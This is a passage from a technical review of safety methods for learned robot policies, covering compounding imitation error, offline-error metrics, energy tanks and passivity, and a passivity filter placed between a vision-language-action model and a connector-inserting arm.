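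Collecting data on what the expert does off the path addresses the problem more directly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues disturb the expert's commands at random during some demonstrations but record the undisturbed commands as correct. For smooth systems that the expert stabilises, the bound on execution error then grows only in proportion to task length, even if the system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for demonstrations whose states are naturally spread out. Such data would also improve the offline test. In the scalar example, a 1-millimetre disturbance makes the two commands differ by 0.2 millimetres, ten times as much as before. In contact, though, moving the rest position by 1 millimetre at a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre changes the force by 5 newtons. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues also doubt that uniform noise suits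 highly dexterous work.

Another option is corrective data, where the expert supplies the right commands for states that the policy has reached. In the simulated locomotion tasks of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the error of behaviour cloning depended strongly on task length, while the error of DAgger, the standard corrective method, depended on it less. However, in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, policies trained on human-corrected data still got stuck repeating an alignment before insertion when the original demonstrations depended on history.

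Many VLAs also introduce error by rounding commands to a fixed set of values. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with task length, again provided that the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense.

### How well offline error predicts success

According to the theory, offline error can mislead. Two studies from 2026 measured how often it does. Both use a rank correlation, which is $-1$ when lower error always goes with higher success.

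Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and compared 82 trained networks over 930 real runs. Within each kind, networks with lower error on held-out demonstrations tended to succeed more often, with correlations between error and success from $-0.23$ to $-0.88$. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and the correlation disappeared among networks trained on the same demonstrations. Across the four kinds, the correlation was $+0.90$, so kinds with higher error tended to succeed more often. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

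Part of that inversion comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of steps. The main cause is that the policy with the lowest error left the arm in its rest pose in 96 per cent of its runs. Scoring against demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When Cowling cut the idle moments from the start of the training demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the offline scores got slightly worse. Two VLAs scored over the same number of steps had nearly equal offline error. They succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of all runs, and in 71 and 73 per cent of the runs in which the arm started.

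The arm in these tests sat still rather than running away, so the results are not evidence that exponential compounding is common. They do confirm that a policy can fail in states the recordings leave out. One author ran the tests, with one arm on one task, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a better offline score. It counts errors only in the stretches that decide the task, such as grasping, making contact and inserting, and adjusts for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated policies, its correlation with success was $-0.87$, compared with $-0.61$ for the ordinary average error. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error tended to be higher for more successful policies ($+0.90$), while the new score was correctly lower ($-0.70$). These stretches seem like the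 right place to measure error for contact work. However, the score still measures error on the expert's states, and it predicts task success. Neither study tested whether offline error predicts contact force or energy.

### Certificates learned from recordings

When a policy lacks stability, one can try to learn a proof of stability together with the policy. *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (Rezazadeh, Kolarich and colleagues, 2022) does this with a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance by which any two motions of the controlled robot get steadily closer. The method first learns a model of the robot's dynamics from recordings, then uses it to generate extra motions from randomly chosen states. Training adjusts the policy and the metric until these motions converge on the recorded ones. In simulated goal-reaching tasks, the policies converged faster and were more robust.

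The extra motions cover states outside the recordings, which behaviour cloning does not, but they come from the model. In the scalar example, a model in which 75 per cent of a deviation remains after each step fits recordings on the path perfectly. With the learned response, this model multiplies the deviation by 0.9 per step, so the policy is certified as contracting, although the real factor is 1.1. The certificate would hold for the real robot if the model's error were proven to be below 0.1, but here the error is 0.2. Recordings made in free air can hardly establish a bound on the model's error during contact, where the object changes the dynamics.

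### What an energy bound adds

Passivity needs no such model. As long as its measurements are right, an energy tank limits the injected energy even in states that no recording contains. If the 3-kilogram arm starts from rest without friction and its tank holds 1 joule, the motors cannot drive the hand faster than 0.82 metres per second however long the faulty policy runs, so exponential growth has to stop at that speed.

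The tank has no information about the hand's intended position. At ten commands per second, the policy with the factor of 1.1 reaches that speed only when the hand is more than 80 centimetres off the path. The 12-millimetre error uses almost none of the allowance, and the tank does not correct it.

Pressing on something stiff also takes little energy. If the hand's spring has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and the surface one of 50,000, the 12-millimetre error produces 53 newtons and puts about 0.03 joules into the surface. If the policy keeps pushing slowly, it doesn't use up the joule until the force passes 300 newtons, long after a force limit of 60 newtons would have acted.

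## A door-opening policy given a fixed energy allowance

An energy tank can be added to an existing policy that was trained without considering energy. In 2023, early in the literature on learned policies, Zanella and colleagues put a tank between an unchanged network and the motors of a simulated arm that opens a door. Choosing the energy allowance is harder than tracking the energy used.

### Counting joules once per step

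A digital controller updates its motor commands at fixed intervals. If it holds the joint torques $\tau_k$ constant during step $k$, the motors' work in that step is

$$\Delta e_k = \tau_k^{\top}(q_{k+1}-q_k),$$

where $q_k$ and $q_{k+1}$ are the joint angles at the start and end of the step. This is exact however long the step lasts. Multiplying power by time is not. Suppose that a motor applies 1 newton-metre for 20 milliseconds to a resting joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m². The joint turns by 0.002 radians and gains 0.002 joules, as the formula gives. The power at the start of the step is zero, so an estimate based on it is zero too, and an estimate based on the speed at the end is twice the true value.

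Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017) point out in *Energy in Robotics* that the formula needs constant torque and a position sensor on the motor itself. In their simulation of a motor lifting a mass, the controller performed visibly worse at five updates per second, but the energy count stayed exact. The sensor's resolution does introduce an error, though. With 4,096 counts per turn and a torque of 10 newton-metres, the energy calculated for one step can be wrong by up to 0.015 joules. If every error had the same sign, the total error would grow by 0.8 joules per second at 50 steps per second, and by 15 joules per second at 1,000. This would happen only if the motor jittered in the worst possible way within a single count. As long as the torque changes slowly, the errors mostly cancel.

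Zanella and colleagues charge the tank for positive work and never refund negative work. Let $E_k$ be the robot's mechanical energy at step $k$, $e_k$ the tank's level and $T$ the length of a step. Their theorem states that if the torque is constant within each step, then

$$(E_{k+1}+e_{k+1})-(E_k+e_k)\;\le\;\int_{kT}^{(k+1)T}F^{\top}v\,dt.$$

The proof is the same as for the basic tank, but carried out one step at a time. It assumes that the robot without its motors is an ordinary mechanical system with friction.

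The cut-off is what limits the energy, because the inequality would still hold if the tank's level fell far below zero. The cut-off can overshoot by one step's energy, which is 0.4 joules for a joint turning at 1 radian per second under 20 newton-metres at 50 steps per second. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) prevents most of this overshoot by scaling down each command so that, at the current speed, it cannot use more energy than the tank has left.

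Designers also have to decide which commands to allow when the tank is empty. With the basic cut-off, which Zanella and colleagues keep, a moving arm can no longer brake. Folkertsma and Stramigioli block only commands that would add energy. They gave a motor 5 joules to lift a 1-kilogram mass. The motor raised the mass until the allowance was gone and then held it still, which takes no mechanical work. Setting the torque to zero at that point could have let the mass drop. When someone pulled the mass down by hand, that work refilled the tank and the motor started lifting again.

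### The door

The door policy was a trained network that its makers had published online. It controls a seven-joint arm that has to turn a handle and open a door whose position changes between episodes. Fifty times per second, it sends target joint velocities, which a simple controller turns into torques. Zanella and colleagues ran the policy for 100 normal episodes without a tank and set the allowance to the highest energy use in any of them. They then disturbed the arm with an external force field. The total energy used kept climbing without the tank, but adding the tank stopped it at the allowance without retraining the network.

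Disturbed robots often behave like this. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) explains that when something hinders a robot following a path, the controller works to reduce the error, and the energy this generates can grow without limit.

Zanella and colleagues chose the strength of the force field so that the tank would run empty. The experiment therefore confirms that the cut-off works, but not how often a door-opening policy would need it. They report energy but not the contact force or how often the disturbed arm still opened the door.

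They also call the spending without a tank "unbounded", but this may be less serious than it sounds, because their rule counts the energy spent and never subtracts the energy returned. For example, if the 3-kilogram hand swings 3 centimetres to either side on a fixed, undamped spring of 300 newtons per metre, the system is passive and its energy never exceeds 0.135 joules. But on every half-swing the spring gives the hand 0.135 joules and then takes it back, and the rule counts only the energy given. The recorded spending therefore rises forever, and a 1-joule tank is empty within two and a half seconds. So a rising total does not prove that the policy was feeding energy into the door, because it may have been moving the same energy back and forth.

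### A pendulum trained on a budget

Zanella and colleagues used the tank during training in a second simulation, in which a motor had to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. They trained one set of policies without a tank and another with a tank holding as much energy as the first set needed after training, using five random seeds for each.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually assume that the current observation is enough to predict what happens next. Training with a tank can break this assumption, because the tank's level depends on everything the robot has done so far, and a policy that cannot observe the level cannot predict when the motors will shut off. Adding the level to the observations would fix this. Zanella and colleagues instead ended the episode when the tank ran empty. This required non-negative rewards, because otherwise a policy might learn to drain the tank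 on purpose to avoid further negative rewards.

Policies trained with and without an energy tank reached nearly the same reward and accuracy. Those with a tank learned more slowly because depletion kept cutting their exploration short, but once trained they moved more smoothly and used less energy. During training, the policies without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy. Much of that gap exists because the tank prevents an episode from going far beyond the allowance, however wildly the policy explores. An engineer training on real hardware would still want that limit. The pendulum touches nothing, though, so the experiment did not test contact stability.

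### How large the allowance should be

The theorem holds for a tank of any size, so any robot that runs on a battery is already passive. If the battery holds one kilowatt-hour, the robot can deliver at most 3.6 million joules plus any energy it had stored elsewhere. Calling a robot passive therefore conveys very little without the energy limit in joules.

Zanella and colleagues base the allowance on the *task energy*, the lowest starting tank level at which the robot can finish its task. If the allowance is slightly higher than this, normal runs are unaffected, and an empty tank indicates that something unusual has happened.

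If episodes are independent and vary in the same way, the chance that the next one uses more energy than the highest of 100 earlier ones, and so sets off a false alarm, is 1 in 101. A robot that opens a thousand doors a day, with its allowance set exactly as in the experiment, would go limp needlessly about ten times a day, so the allowance needs a margin. Real doors also differ from simulated ones, and a stiff hinge takes extra energy to move even when nothing is wrong. In Folkertsma and Stramigioli's lifting test, 5 joules should have raised the mass by about half a metre, but it stopped short because gearbox friction used up part of the allowance.

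The alarm can also come too late, because the tank starts with enough energy for the whole task and a fault in the first second can use all of it. Some earlier designs compare the robot's power with an expected profile, which Zanella and colleagues consider too rigid for complex tasks. Capping the power is simpler. In *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects*, Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues (2022) used a hand-designed controller to make a flying robot push a cart over a small obstacle. Without power limits, the robot accelerated so quickly that they had to stop the run. When they added the limits, the robot got the cart over the obstacle but never reached the requested pushing force. In another run, the tank ran empty after the cart had moved 0.3 metres. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can be too conservative for the robot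 to finish its task.

### A cart and pole with 312 joules

In *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real hardware at the University of Verona. Their policy pushes a cart along a rail so that a pole hinged to it swings up and balances. The policy observes the tank's level, and training penalises it for emptying the tank. Once the pole is nearly upright, a conventional linear controller takes over. They keep the cut-off in place after training because a policy learns to stay within the limit only in states it has visited, and the training method does not guarantee that it will do so even in those states.

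In simulation, this policy used less energy than both a policy trained without the constraint and a standard swing-up controller. It also learned slightly faster than the unconstrained policy, whereas the tank had slowed learning in the pendulum experiment. This is probably because Piccinelli and colleagues let episodes continue after the tank ran empty. The drawback is that their tank did not limit anything during training.

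On the real apparatus, the policy balanced the pole in under 3 seconds, compared with 5 for the standard controller. The pole then received a series of pushes, and the controllers coped with the small ones. A large push about 30 seconds into the run made the policy use up the energy left in the tank. The motor force went to zero, and the pole swung freely and did not come back up. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as the tank keeping the system safe, and add that topping up the tank would let the policy recover. That seems fair for an 80-gram pole, but an arm that lost motor force while holding something heavy over a person's foot could injure that person.

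The cart's energy tank started with 312 joules, based on what the standard controller used. Lifting the pole from hanging to upright takes about 0.17 joules. Since the cart and pole end up at rest, all the other energy the motor puts in has to go into friction. A robot with a lot of friction therefore needs a large tank for ordinary work, and that tank also allows a lot of energy to go into a contact.

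Piccinelli and colleagues also trained a simulated six-joint arm, a UR5, to move to a target posture. They gave its tank a starting state of 500. By their formula, half the square of the state, this is 125,000 joules, enough to lift 100 kilograms by 127 metres. The tank did not run out, which is unsurprising because emptying it in the 1.5 seconds before the learned policy handed over to the linear controller would have taken an average of 83 kilowatts. Their paper warns against arbitrarily high starting levels.

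The proofs also have gaps. The tank does not monitor the linear controller, so the robot is not proven passive while that controller is running. The theorem that the whole system settles at its target assumes that the learned policy always brings the robot back to a state from which the linear controller can take over. An empty tank prevents this, as happened after the large push.

### Whether a robot has to be passive

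This work rests on a claim known as "passivity as must", which goes back to Stramigioli's *Energy-Aware Robotics* (2015). Nobody can model everything that a robot will touch outside a factory, and on this view it is a mistake to make even a mild assumption about it, such as linearity. For any robot that is not passive, there is some passive object that can destabilise it, so the robot must be passive. The lecture slides *Energy (and Geometrical) Aware Robotics* (2017) promise "Never problems with stability" if the robot is passive. Folkertsma and Stramigioli more cautiously concede in a footnote that the robot might never meet the destabilising object in practice, but they still call passivity a necessary condition from a control perspective. Zanella and colleagues agree with them.

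Califano, Stramigioli and two colleagues give the best collection of objections to requiring passivity. They note that far from all control engineers share the requirement, and that it is unrelated to how well a robot does its job. A design that ignores the object is unlikely to be the best one for handling it. Folkertsma and Stramigioli also admit that strict passivity can reduce accuracy or speed unacceptably in robots with a lot of friction.

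Zanella and colleagues have a decent answer to the complaint about performance. They train the policy for performance alone, measure how much energy it needs, and then add an energy tank that doesn't affect normal runs. This works for opening a door, which ends after a few seconds.

A fixed energy allowance works less well for tasks with no fixed end. Califano and colleagues give the example of walking, which needs a continual supply of energy. Similarly, a robot hand wiping a table at 0.2 metres per second against 10 newtons of friction delivers 2 watts, or 57,600 joules in an eight-hour shift. A tank filled for the whole shift offers hardly any protection in the first minute. A supervising program could instead add 2 joules every second, but then the total energy has no limit and, strictly speaking, the robot is no longer passive. This would still limit average power, which may well be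 the more useful guarantee.

Designers also have to decide how much energy to put in the tank and when to refill it, and Califano and colleagues expect complex tasks to need case-by-case rules for this. They also describe designers' circular habit of starting with a passive controller, adding a safety rule that destroys passivity, and then adding a tank to restore it. They question why a command that is already safe should be made passive, and suggest relaxing the passivity requirement and using tanks mainly to measure energy and power.

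This seems right, and the battery example shows why. Any finite tank satisfies the requirement, so the requirement alone does not provide protection. Protection depends on how many joules the tank holds, and choosing that number requires knowledge of the task and its objects, which the argument for passivity was meant to make unnecessary. The door policy's task energy came from 100 episodes with particular simulated doors. The tank's one remaining advantage is that its energy limit holds even if the engineer has misjudged the doors.

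### Guarantees that use knowledge of the partner

If some knowledge of the partner is needed anyway, the controller could use it from the start. In *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction*, Buerger (2007) argues that requiring passivity often leads to unacceptable performance in robots that exchange large forces with people. These robots have heavy motors, and using control to mask their weight threatens stability. Buerger compares a passive controller with one that uses limited knowledge of how human limbs respond. Buerger and Hogan (2007) develop this second approach, called *complementary stability*, in *Complementary Stability and Loop Shaping for Improved Human–Robot Interaction*.

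The mass with negative damping from the first section is stable only when coupled to something that supplies more than 1 newton-second per metre of damping. If every user's arm supplies that much, the robot is stable in use even though it is not passive, but its oscillation grows when it touches a bare spring, which supplies no damping. The method therefore depends on an accurate description of the people and objects the robot will touch.

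A more modest response is to keep passivity but give up only as much performance as it requires. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) states that passivity is conservative and that robots can be stable without it. It derives the exact conditions for passivity when a motor drives its load through a spring, so that designers need not use stricter limits than necessary.

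A system has *input-to-state stability* if its state stays within a bound set by its starting point and the size of the disturbances acting on it, with the effect of the starting point fading over time. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues assumes a stricter version. Input-to-state stability suits disturbances that do not depend on the robot, such as gusts of wind. But a contact force grows with the robot's motion and has no size fixed in advance, so Hogan and Buerger's flexible arm can have this property in free air and still go unstable against a stiff spring.

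The usual remedy is the *small-gain* condition, which requires that a disturbance shrink each time it goes round the loop. A hand with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre gives way by 2 millimetres per newton. A surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre pushes back with 100 newtons when pressed in by 2 millimetres. The loop gain is 100, above the limit of 1, yet an ordinary spring-damper hand is stable on that surface. A passivity argument can prove this stability because it relies on the direction of energy flow rather than the size of the response. This is a good reason for passivity's popularity in contact work.

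A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive as long as the robot is inside a permitted set of states, for instance below a speed limit. The controller changes each command as little as possible while making sure that $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ for some positive constant $\alpha$, so that $h$ cannot fall below zero. This limits what engineers often care about directly, such as speed or position. But contact forces enter the calculation. For a hand of mass $m$ with a speed limit $v_{\max}$, we have $h = v_{\max}^2 - v^2$ and

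$$\dot h = -\frac{2v\,(F+u)}{m},$$

where $u$ is the motor force and $F$ the outside push. Without a measurement of $F$ or a bound on it, the controller cannot know which $u$ is enough.

A controller can combine barriers with passivity. In *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020), a person pushed a robot arm out of its permitted region. The controller couldn't prevent that, but it brought the arm back while staying passive. *Constrained Passive Interaction Control* (2024) also combines the two, and argues for keeping passivity on the usual grounds that standard stability proofs are hard to apply when a robot works with a person whose intentions and dynamics are unknown.

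Some designers accept a brief loss of passivity. In *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024), a robot and a person carry an object together, and the robot stiffens as its estimate of where the person wants to go becomes more certain. It can lose passivity while that certainty rises. In the experiments the stiffening lasted 0.75 seconds, and a proof bounds the energy the robot can add in that time. The paper calls this desirable because the robot should take the lead when its estimate of the goal is certain.

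## A vision-language-action model inserting connectors behind a passivity filter

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It can identify which socket an instruction refers to, but it runs too slowly to react to contact. In *PaCo-VLA*, Cao, Li and You (2026) therefore put a *passivity filter* between a VLA and a robot arm that inserts connectors. The filter is ordinary software that alters the model's commands to enforce energy limits. Cao, Li and You also ran other policies with and without a filter, and their own model with corrupted inputs, so the experiments partly separate the filter's contribution from the model's.

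### Slow commands and fast contact

In PaCo-VLA, the cameras deliver ten images per second, the VLA must return a proposal within 0.2 seconds, and the controller accepts a proposal until it is 0.3 seconds old. The controller runs 250 times per second, so up to 75 control steps can depend on one proposal. Suppose the rest position of the hand's virtual spring advances at 5 centimetres per second and the plug catches on the rim of the socket. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the contact force grows by 0.2 newtons in one control step and by 15 newtons in 0.3 seconds.

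In *ForceDelta-VLA*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how such delay affects real arms. Their VLA takes about 190 milliseconds per prediction, and a small second network uses recent force readings to correct the planned motion in 2.4 milliseconds. They added 200 milliseconds of delay to the VLA during USB and plug insertion. With the fast corrections, success fell by 15 percentage points and mean peak force rose by 3.7 newtons, compared with 25 points and 9.6 newtons when a slow VLA ran alone. Each condition had only 20 trials, so a 15-point drop is three trials, and the force figures come from successful trials only. In the failures, the planned motion often kept advancing after the connector had jammed.

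Other designs handle the wait for the model's output differently. In *CW-WAM* (2026), the wait lasts 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, during which the robot holds its last planned pose and yields to contact through admittance control. *FAVLA* (2026) raises the update rate when it predicts a change in contact.

### From proposal to command

Cao and colleagues use OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, and leave it unchanged. A small added network, trained on 30 episodes, turns its internal representation into a proposal. The proposal names the object and slot, the stage of the task and whether to recover from an error. It also gives a virtual mass $M$, damping $D$ and stiffness $K$ for each of the six directions in which the hand can move or turn. The stage selects a predefined motion, so the VLA never steers the hand directly. In each direction, the controller computes the hand's motion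 from the measured force $F$:

$$M\dot v + Dv + Kx = F,$$

where $x$ and $v$ are displacement and velocity relative to a reference that follows the predefined motion.

The filter first clips the three numbers to fixed ranges. For straight-line motion, these are 0.1 to 10 kilograms, 5 to 500 newton-seconds per metre and 0 to 2,000 newtons per metre.

It then checks the damping. With a changing mass as well as a changing stiffness, the energy balance of the virtual hand is

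$$\dot S = Fv - \left(D - \tfrac12 \dot M\right)v^2 + \tfrac12\dot K x^2,$$

so the damper can absorb the effect of a growing mass only if $2D$ is at least $\dot M$. The filter demands slightly more at every step of length $\Delta t$:

$$2D_k - \frac{M_k - M_{k-1}}{\Delta t} \ge 2d, \qquad d = 2.$$

If a proposal raises the mass from 1 to 3 kilograms in one 4-millisecond step, the fraction is 500 and the damping must be at least 252 newton-seconds per metre. The filter raises the damping if it can, and otherwise reduces the jump in mass. The condition is lenient because, at maximum damping, it allows the mass to rise by almost 4 kilograms per step and so go from its lowest to its highest value in three steps.

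The condition has no term for stiffness. An energy tank covers stiffness, and it charges for mass as well. For a proposed change the charge is

$$A = \tfrac12\sum_i [\Delta M_i]_+\,\bar v_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i[\Delta K_i]_+\,\bar x_i^2,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ keeps only increases and $\bar x_i$ and $\bar v_i$ are assumed upper limits on displacement and speed. The tank starts at 10 joules, may not fall below 0.5, and pays 1.2 times the charge. With a displacement limit of 3 centimetres, the earlier switch from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre costs 0.38 joules, so the tank can pay for 25 of them even if it gets nothing back. It does get something back, because the filter credits it with the energy that the virtual damper dissipates, up to a cap of 20 joules.

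When the tank holds too little energy for the full change, the filter scales the whole proposal down to the fraction that the tank can supply. If a proposal stiffens the hand along the insertion direction and softens it sideways, an empty tank blocks both changes, although softening needs no energy from the tank.

A separate force monitor runs in parallel. It slows the motion to 40 per cent at a sideways force of 15 newtons and stops it at 25. It also reacts to torque, to impulse (force accumulated over time) and to a force that rises faster than 6,000 newtons per second. This matches the survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, which defines force safety by magnitude, rate of change and impulse and treats passivity as a complement. Cao and colleagues list no threshold for force along the direction of insertion. The monitor reacts only after the force has appeared. When a hand moves at 5 centimetres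 per second into a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 10 newtons per control step, which equals the gap between the slowing and stopping thresholds.

If the force monitor intervenes, or if a proposal is missing, stale or inconsistent with the task, the controller switches to a recovery setting. It keeps or lowers the mass, raises the damping, softens the spring and does not start the next stage until a valid proposal arrives. The recovery setting passes through the same filter.

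### The reach of the theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that the stored energy $S_k$, which includes the tank, obeys

$$S_k - S_{k-1} \le F_k^{\top}v_k\,\Delta t + \varepsilon_k$$

for any proposals whatsoever, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the numerical error of one step. The proof gets this inequality from the tank and from an assumption that the controller is passive, up to that error, while its settings stay fixed. It does not need the damping condition. Nothing in the theorem bounds the sum of the errors either. If each were a thousandth of a joule with the same sign, the allowance would grow by a quarter of a joule every second.

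The theorem also assumes that displacement and speed stay below $\bar x$ and $\bar v$. If $\bar x$ is 3 centimetres but the hand is 6 centimetres from its reference, the stiffness switch adds 1.26 joules while the tank loses only 0.38.

The energy account has a larger gap, which Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues' proof shares. The account measures motion relative to the reference, so it misses work done while the hand keeps pace with the reference, such as the 0.32 joules it takes to push a connector 16 millimetres into its socket against 20 newtons of friction. If the socket blocks the hand while the reference keeps advancing at 5 centimetres per second, the account counts the motionless socket as a source of energy, at half a watt for a force of 10 newtons. The 10 joules in the tank therefore don't limit how much energy the arm can deliver to the connector. The initial energy sets that limit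 in a standard tank without refunds, according to the review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

Limiting the reference itself can close this gap. In *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the policy shapes an artificial force field that moves the reference, and the controller limits the reference's speed and its distance from the hand. At a constant stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, limits of 2 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second keep the spring force below 20 newtons and the injected power below 2 watts. Total energy can still grow with time, but for a connector these limits on force and power are probably more useful than a passivity proof.

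Finally, the theorem covers the motion that the controller computes, which the real arm then has to follow. Suppose someone pushes the hand back and forth five times per second with up to 10 newtons, and the virtual hand has a mass of 3 kilograms, a damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre and no stiffness. The computed motion absorbs 0.11 watts, but if the arm follows it 20 milliseconds late, the arm gives out 0.21 watts. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), on a robot guide dog, states that its tank proof covers the robot only if tracking errors are negligible, and otherwise covers only the computed system. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) likewise calls its tank result "not a passivity certificate for the complete robot–human system". Cao and colleagues confine their claim to the admittance port, but readers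 could easily take "zero passivity violations" in their abstract as a claim about the arm. Sampling can also make the energy accounting wrong, and *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) measured such violations on hardware.

### Simulated trials with and without the filter

Cao and colleagues first fed the filter 1,000 proposals designed to break it. Without the clipping and damping steps, 50.5 per cent violated the damping condition, and with them none did. The second result was to be expected, because the filter changes each proposal until it meets the condition. The test is a useful check on the code, but it counts only violations of the damping condition, so a policy that added energy to the arm by switching stiffness would have passed even without the filter.

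In a comparison of six controllers on simulated connectors, with 192 trials each, none violated the passivity condition. A controller with fixed settings met it because its mass never changes. PaCo-VLA succeeded most often, in 61 trials against 50 for an energy-tank controller, but chance could explain the difference. PaCo-VLA also had the lowest safe rate, 95.3 per cent, though only by one trial. A trial counts as unsafe if it exceeds a force or torque limit or violates the passivity condition, so PaCo-VLA's nine unsafe trials must have exceeded a force or torque limit.

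To isolate the filter's effect, Cao and colleagues ran five policies with and without it. They had first adapted each policy to the task with 30 episodes. Octo, OpenVLA and π0.5 follow written instructions, while Diffusion Policy and ACT are smaller imitation policies.

| Policy | Trials per condition | Task success without filter | Task success with filter | Safe without filter | Safe with filter |
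|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1,200 | 0% | 0.8% | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Octo | 144 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | 144 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| ACT | 144 | 6.9% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 144 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% |

The filter cut π0.5's unsafe trials from 18 to 6 but did not eliminate them. The number of successes stayed at 38. Octo had no unsafe trials but never completed the task, so a safety rate means little without the success rate.

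PaCo-VLA succeeded in 24.1 per cent of the 1,200 trials and 73.6 per cent of the 144, all of them safe. In the larger set, it uses the same OpenVLA model and 30 episodes as the first row of the table. Adding a filter to OpenVLA's usual output gained nine successes, and keeping the filter but changing what the model outputs gained another 280. Part of that gain must come from the predefined motions, since a policy that outputs its own actions has to learn its movements from the 30 episodes.

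Another experiment kept the filter but corrupted the model's inputs. With correct images and instructions, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 141 of 144 trials. With shuffled instructions, masked images, the wrong object named or out-of-date context, it succeeded in none. Success in this task therefore depended on the model interpreting the scene correctly. In a separate wiping task, PaCo-VLA wiped the right target in the right way in 140 of 144 trials. A controller that received only the mass, damping and stiffness did so in 9, although both completed every path.

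When Cao and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with random ones, only 114 of the 144 trials were safe, even though every proposal went through the filter. The energy inequality holds for any source of proposals, but the contact forces evidently depend on the source. A VLA that proposes sensible settings therefore contributes to safety in a way that a certificate excluding the VLA cannot measure.

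### Connectors and charging plugs on a real arm

On a six-joint arm, Cao and colleagues compared PaCo-VLA with two other controllers, an energy-tank controller and a filtered controller that gets no information from the VLA. In 30 attempts each, PaCo-VLA inserted the connector 27 times, the energy-tank controller 18 times and the controller without the VLA 11 times. PaCo-VLA also ended closer to the socket's centre line, at an average of 0.18 millimetres away, compared with about 0.62 for each of the others.

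Cao and colleagues also report that contact succeeded in 30 trials with PaCo-VLA, 20 with the energy tank and 16 with the controller without the VLA. After contact, PaCo-VLA inserted the connector in 27 of 30 trials and the energy tank in 18 of 20, which is 90 per cent for both. The whole difference between these two therefore arose earlier, when the robot was finding the socket. The controller without the VLA inserted the connector in 11 of 16 trials.

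None of the 90 trials crossed even the lower force threshold, which slows the arm. The experiment is good evidence that the VLA helps the robot insert connectors, but it gives no evidence that the filter prevents excessive force, because the two baselines did not produce excessive force either. Cao and colleagues' evidence for the filter is a pair of force recordings in which an unfiltered VLA produces a sharp spike during alignment and PaCo-VLA does not.

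In a harder test, the arm had to plug in an electric-car charging gun. PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4 of 30. The two systems differ in their model, their output and their motions, so this gap can't be attributed to the filter. All these results come from one group's preprint. PaCo-VLA's success rate in its simulated experiments ranges from 24 to 98 per cent because they use different tasks and criteria.

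### Limiting force directly

A controller can limit contact force without any claim about passivity. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a general vision-language model choose the stiffness about once or twice per second. A controller running at 1,000 steps per second then multiplies that stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, depending on the measured force. They tested three vision-language-action models on eight simulated tasks and stopped any trial in which the force exceeded 30 newtons three times in a row. Average success rose from 9.86 to 17.29 per cent, so most trials still failed. They also replaced the whole low-level controller, so a constant low stiffness might have achieved some of the gain.

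Their rule also shows why tracking energy is useful. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a hand 3 centimetres from its rest position presses with 30 newtons. Cutting the stiffness to a fifth reduces the force to 6 newtons, which is below the limit, so the rule allows the stiffness to rise again while the hand is still displaced, putting 0.36 joules back into the spring. If the hand has moved further out in the meantime, the increase in stiffness adds more energy than the softening removed, and repeating this often enough can sustain a vibration. PaCo-VLA's tank would deduct the energy added by each rise in stiffness.

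Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, use a control barrier function to keep the predicted contact force below a limit. With the standard version, the force still exceeded the limit because the smoothed contact model can predict too little force. Adding a fixed safety margin for this error eliminated the violations in simulations of four systems. The method needs a contact model, which a VLA does not supply, and passivity was meant to avoid the need for one.

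### Improving the controller or the policy instead

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, isolate the controller's contribution by changing only its stiffness and damping and leaving the policy as it is. They fit a simple energy model to the demonstrations, run the policy on the recorded observations, and use the model to estimate how much effort and energy the policy's commands would need. If a command would have to be scaled by a factor $s$ to stay within the demonstrators' usual range, they multiply the stiffness by $s^2$, because the energy in a spring grows with the square of its stretch. For $s = 0.8$, the stiffness falls to 64 per cent of its original value. The new settings stay fixed after that.

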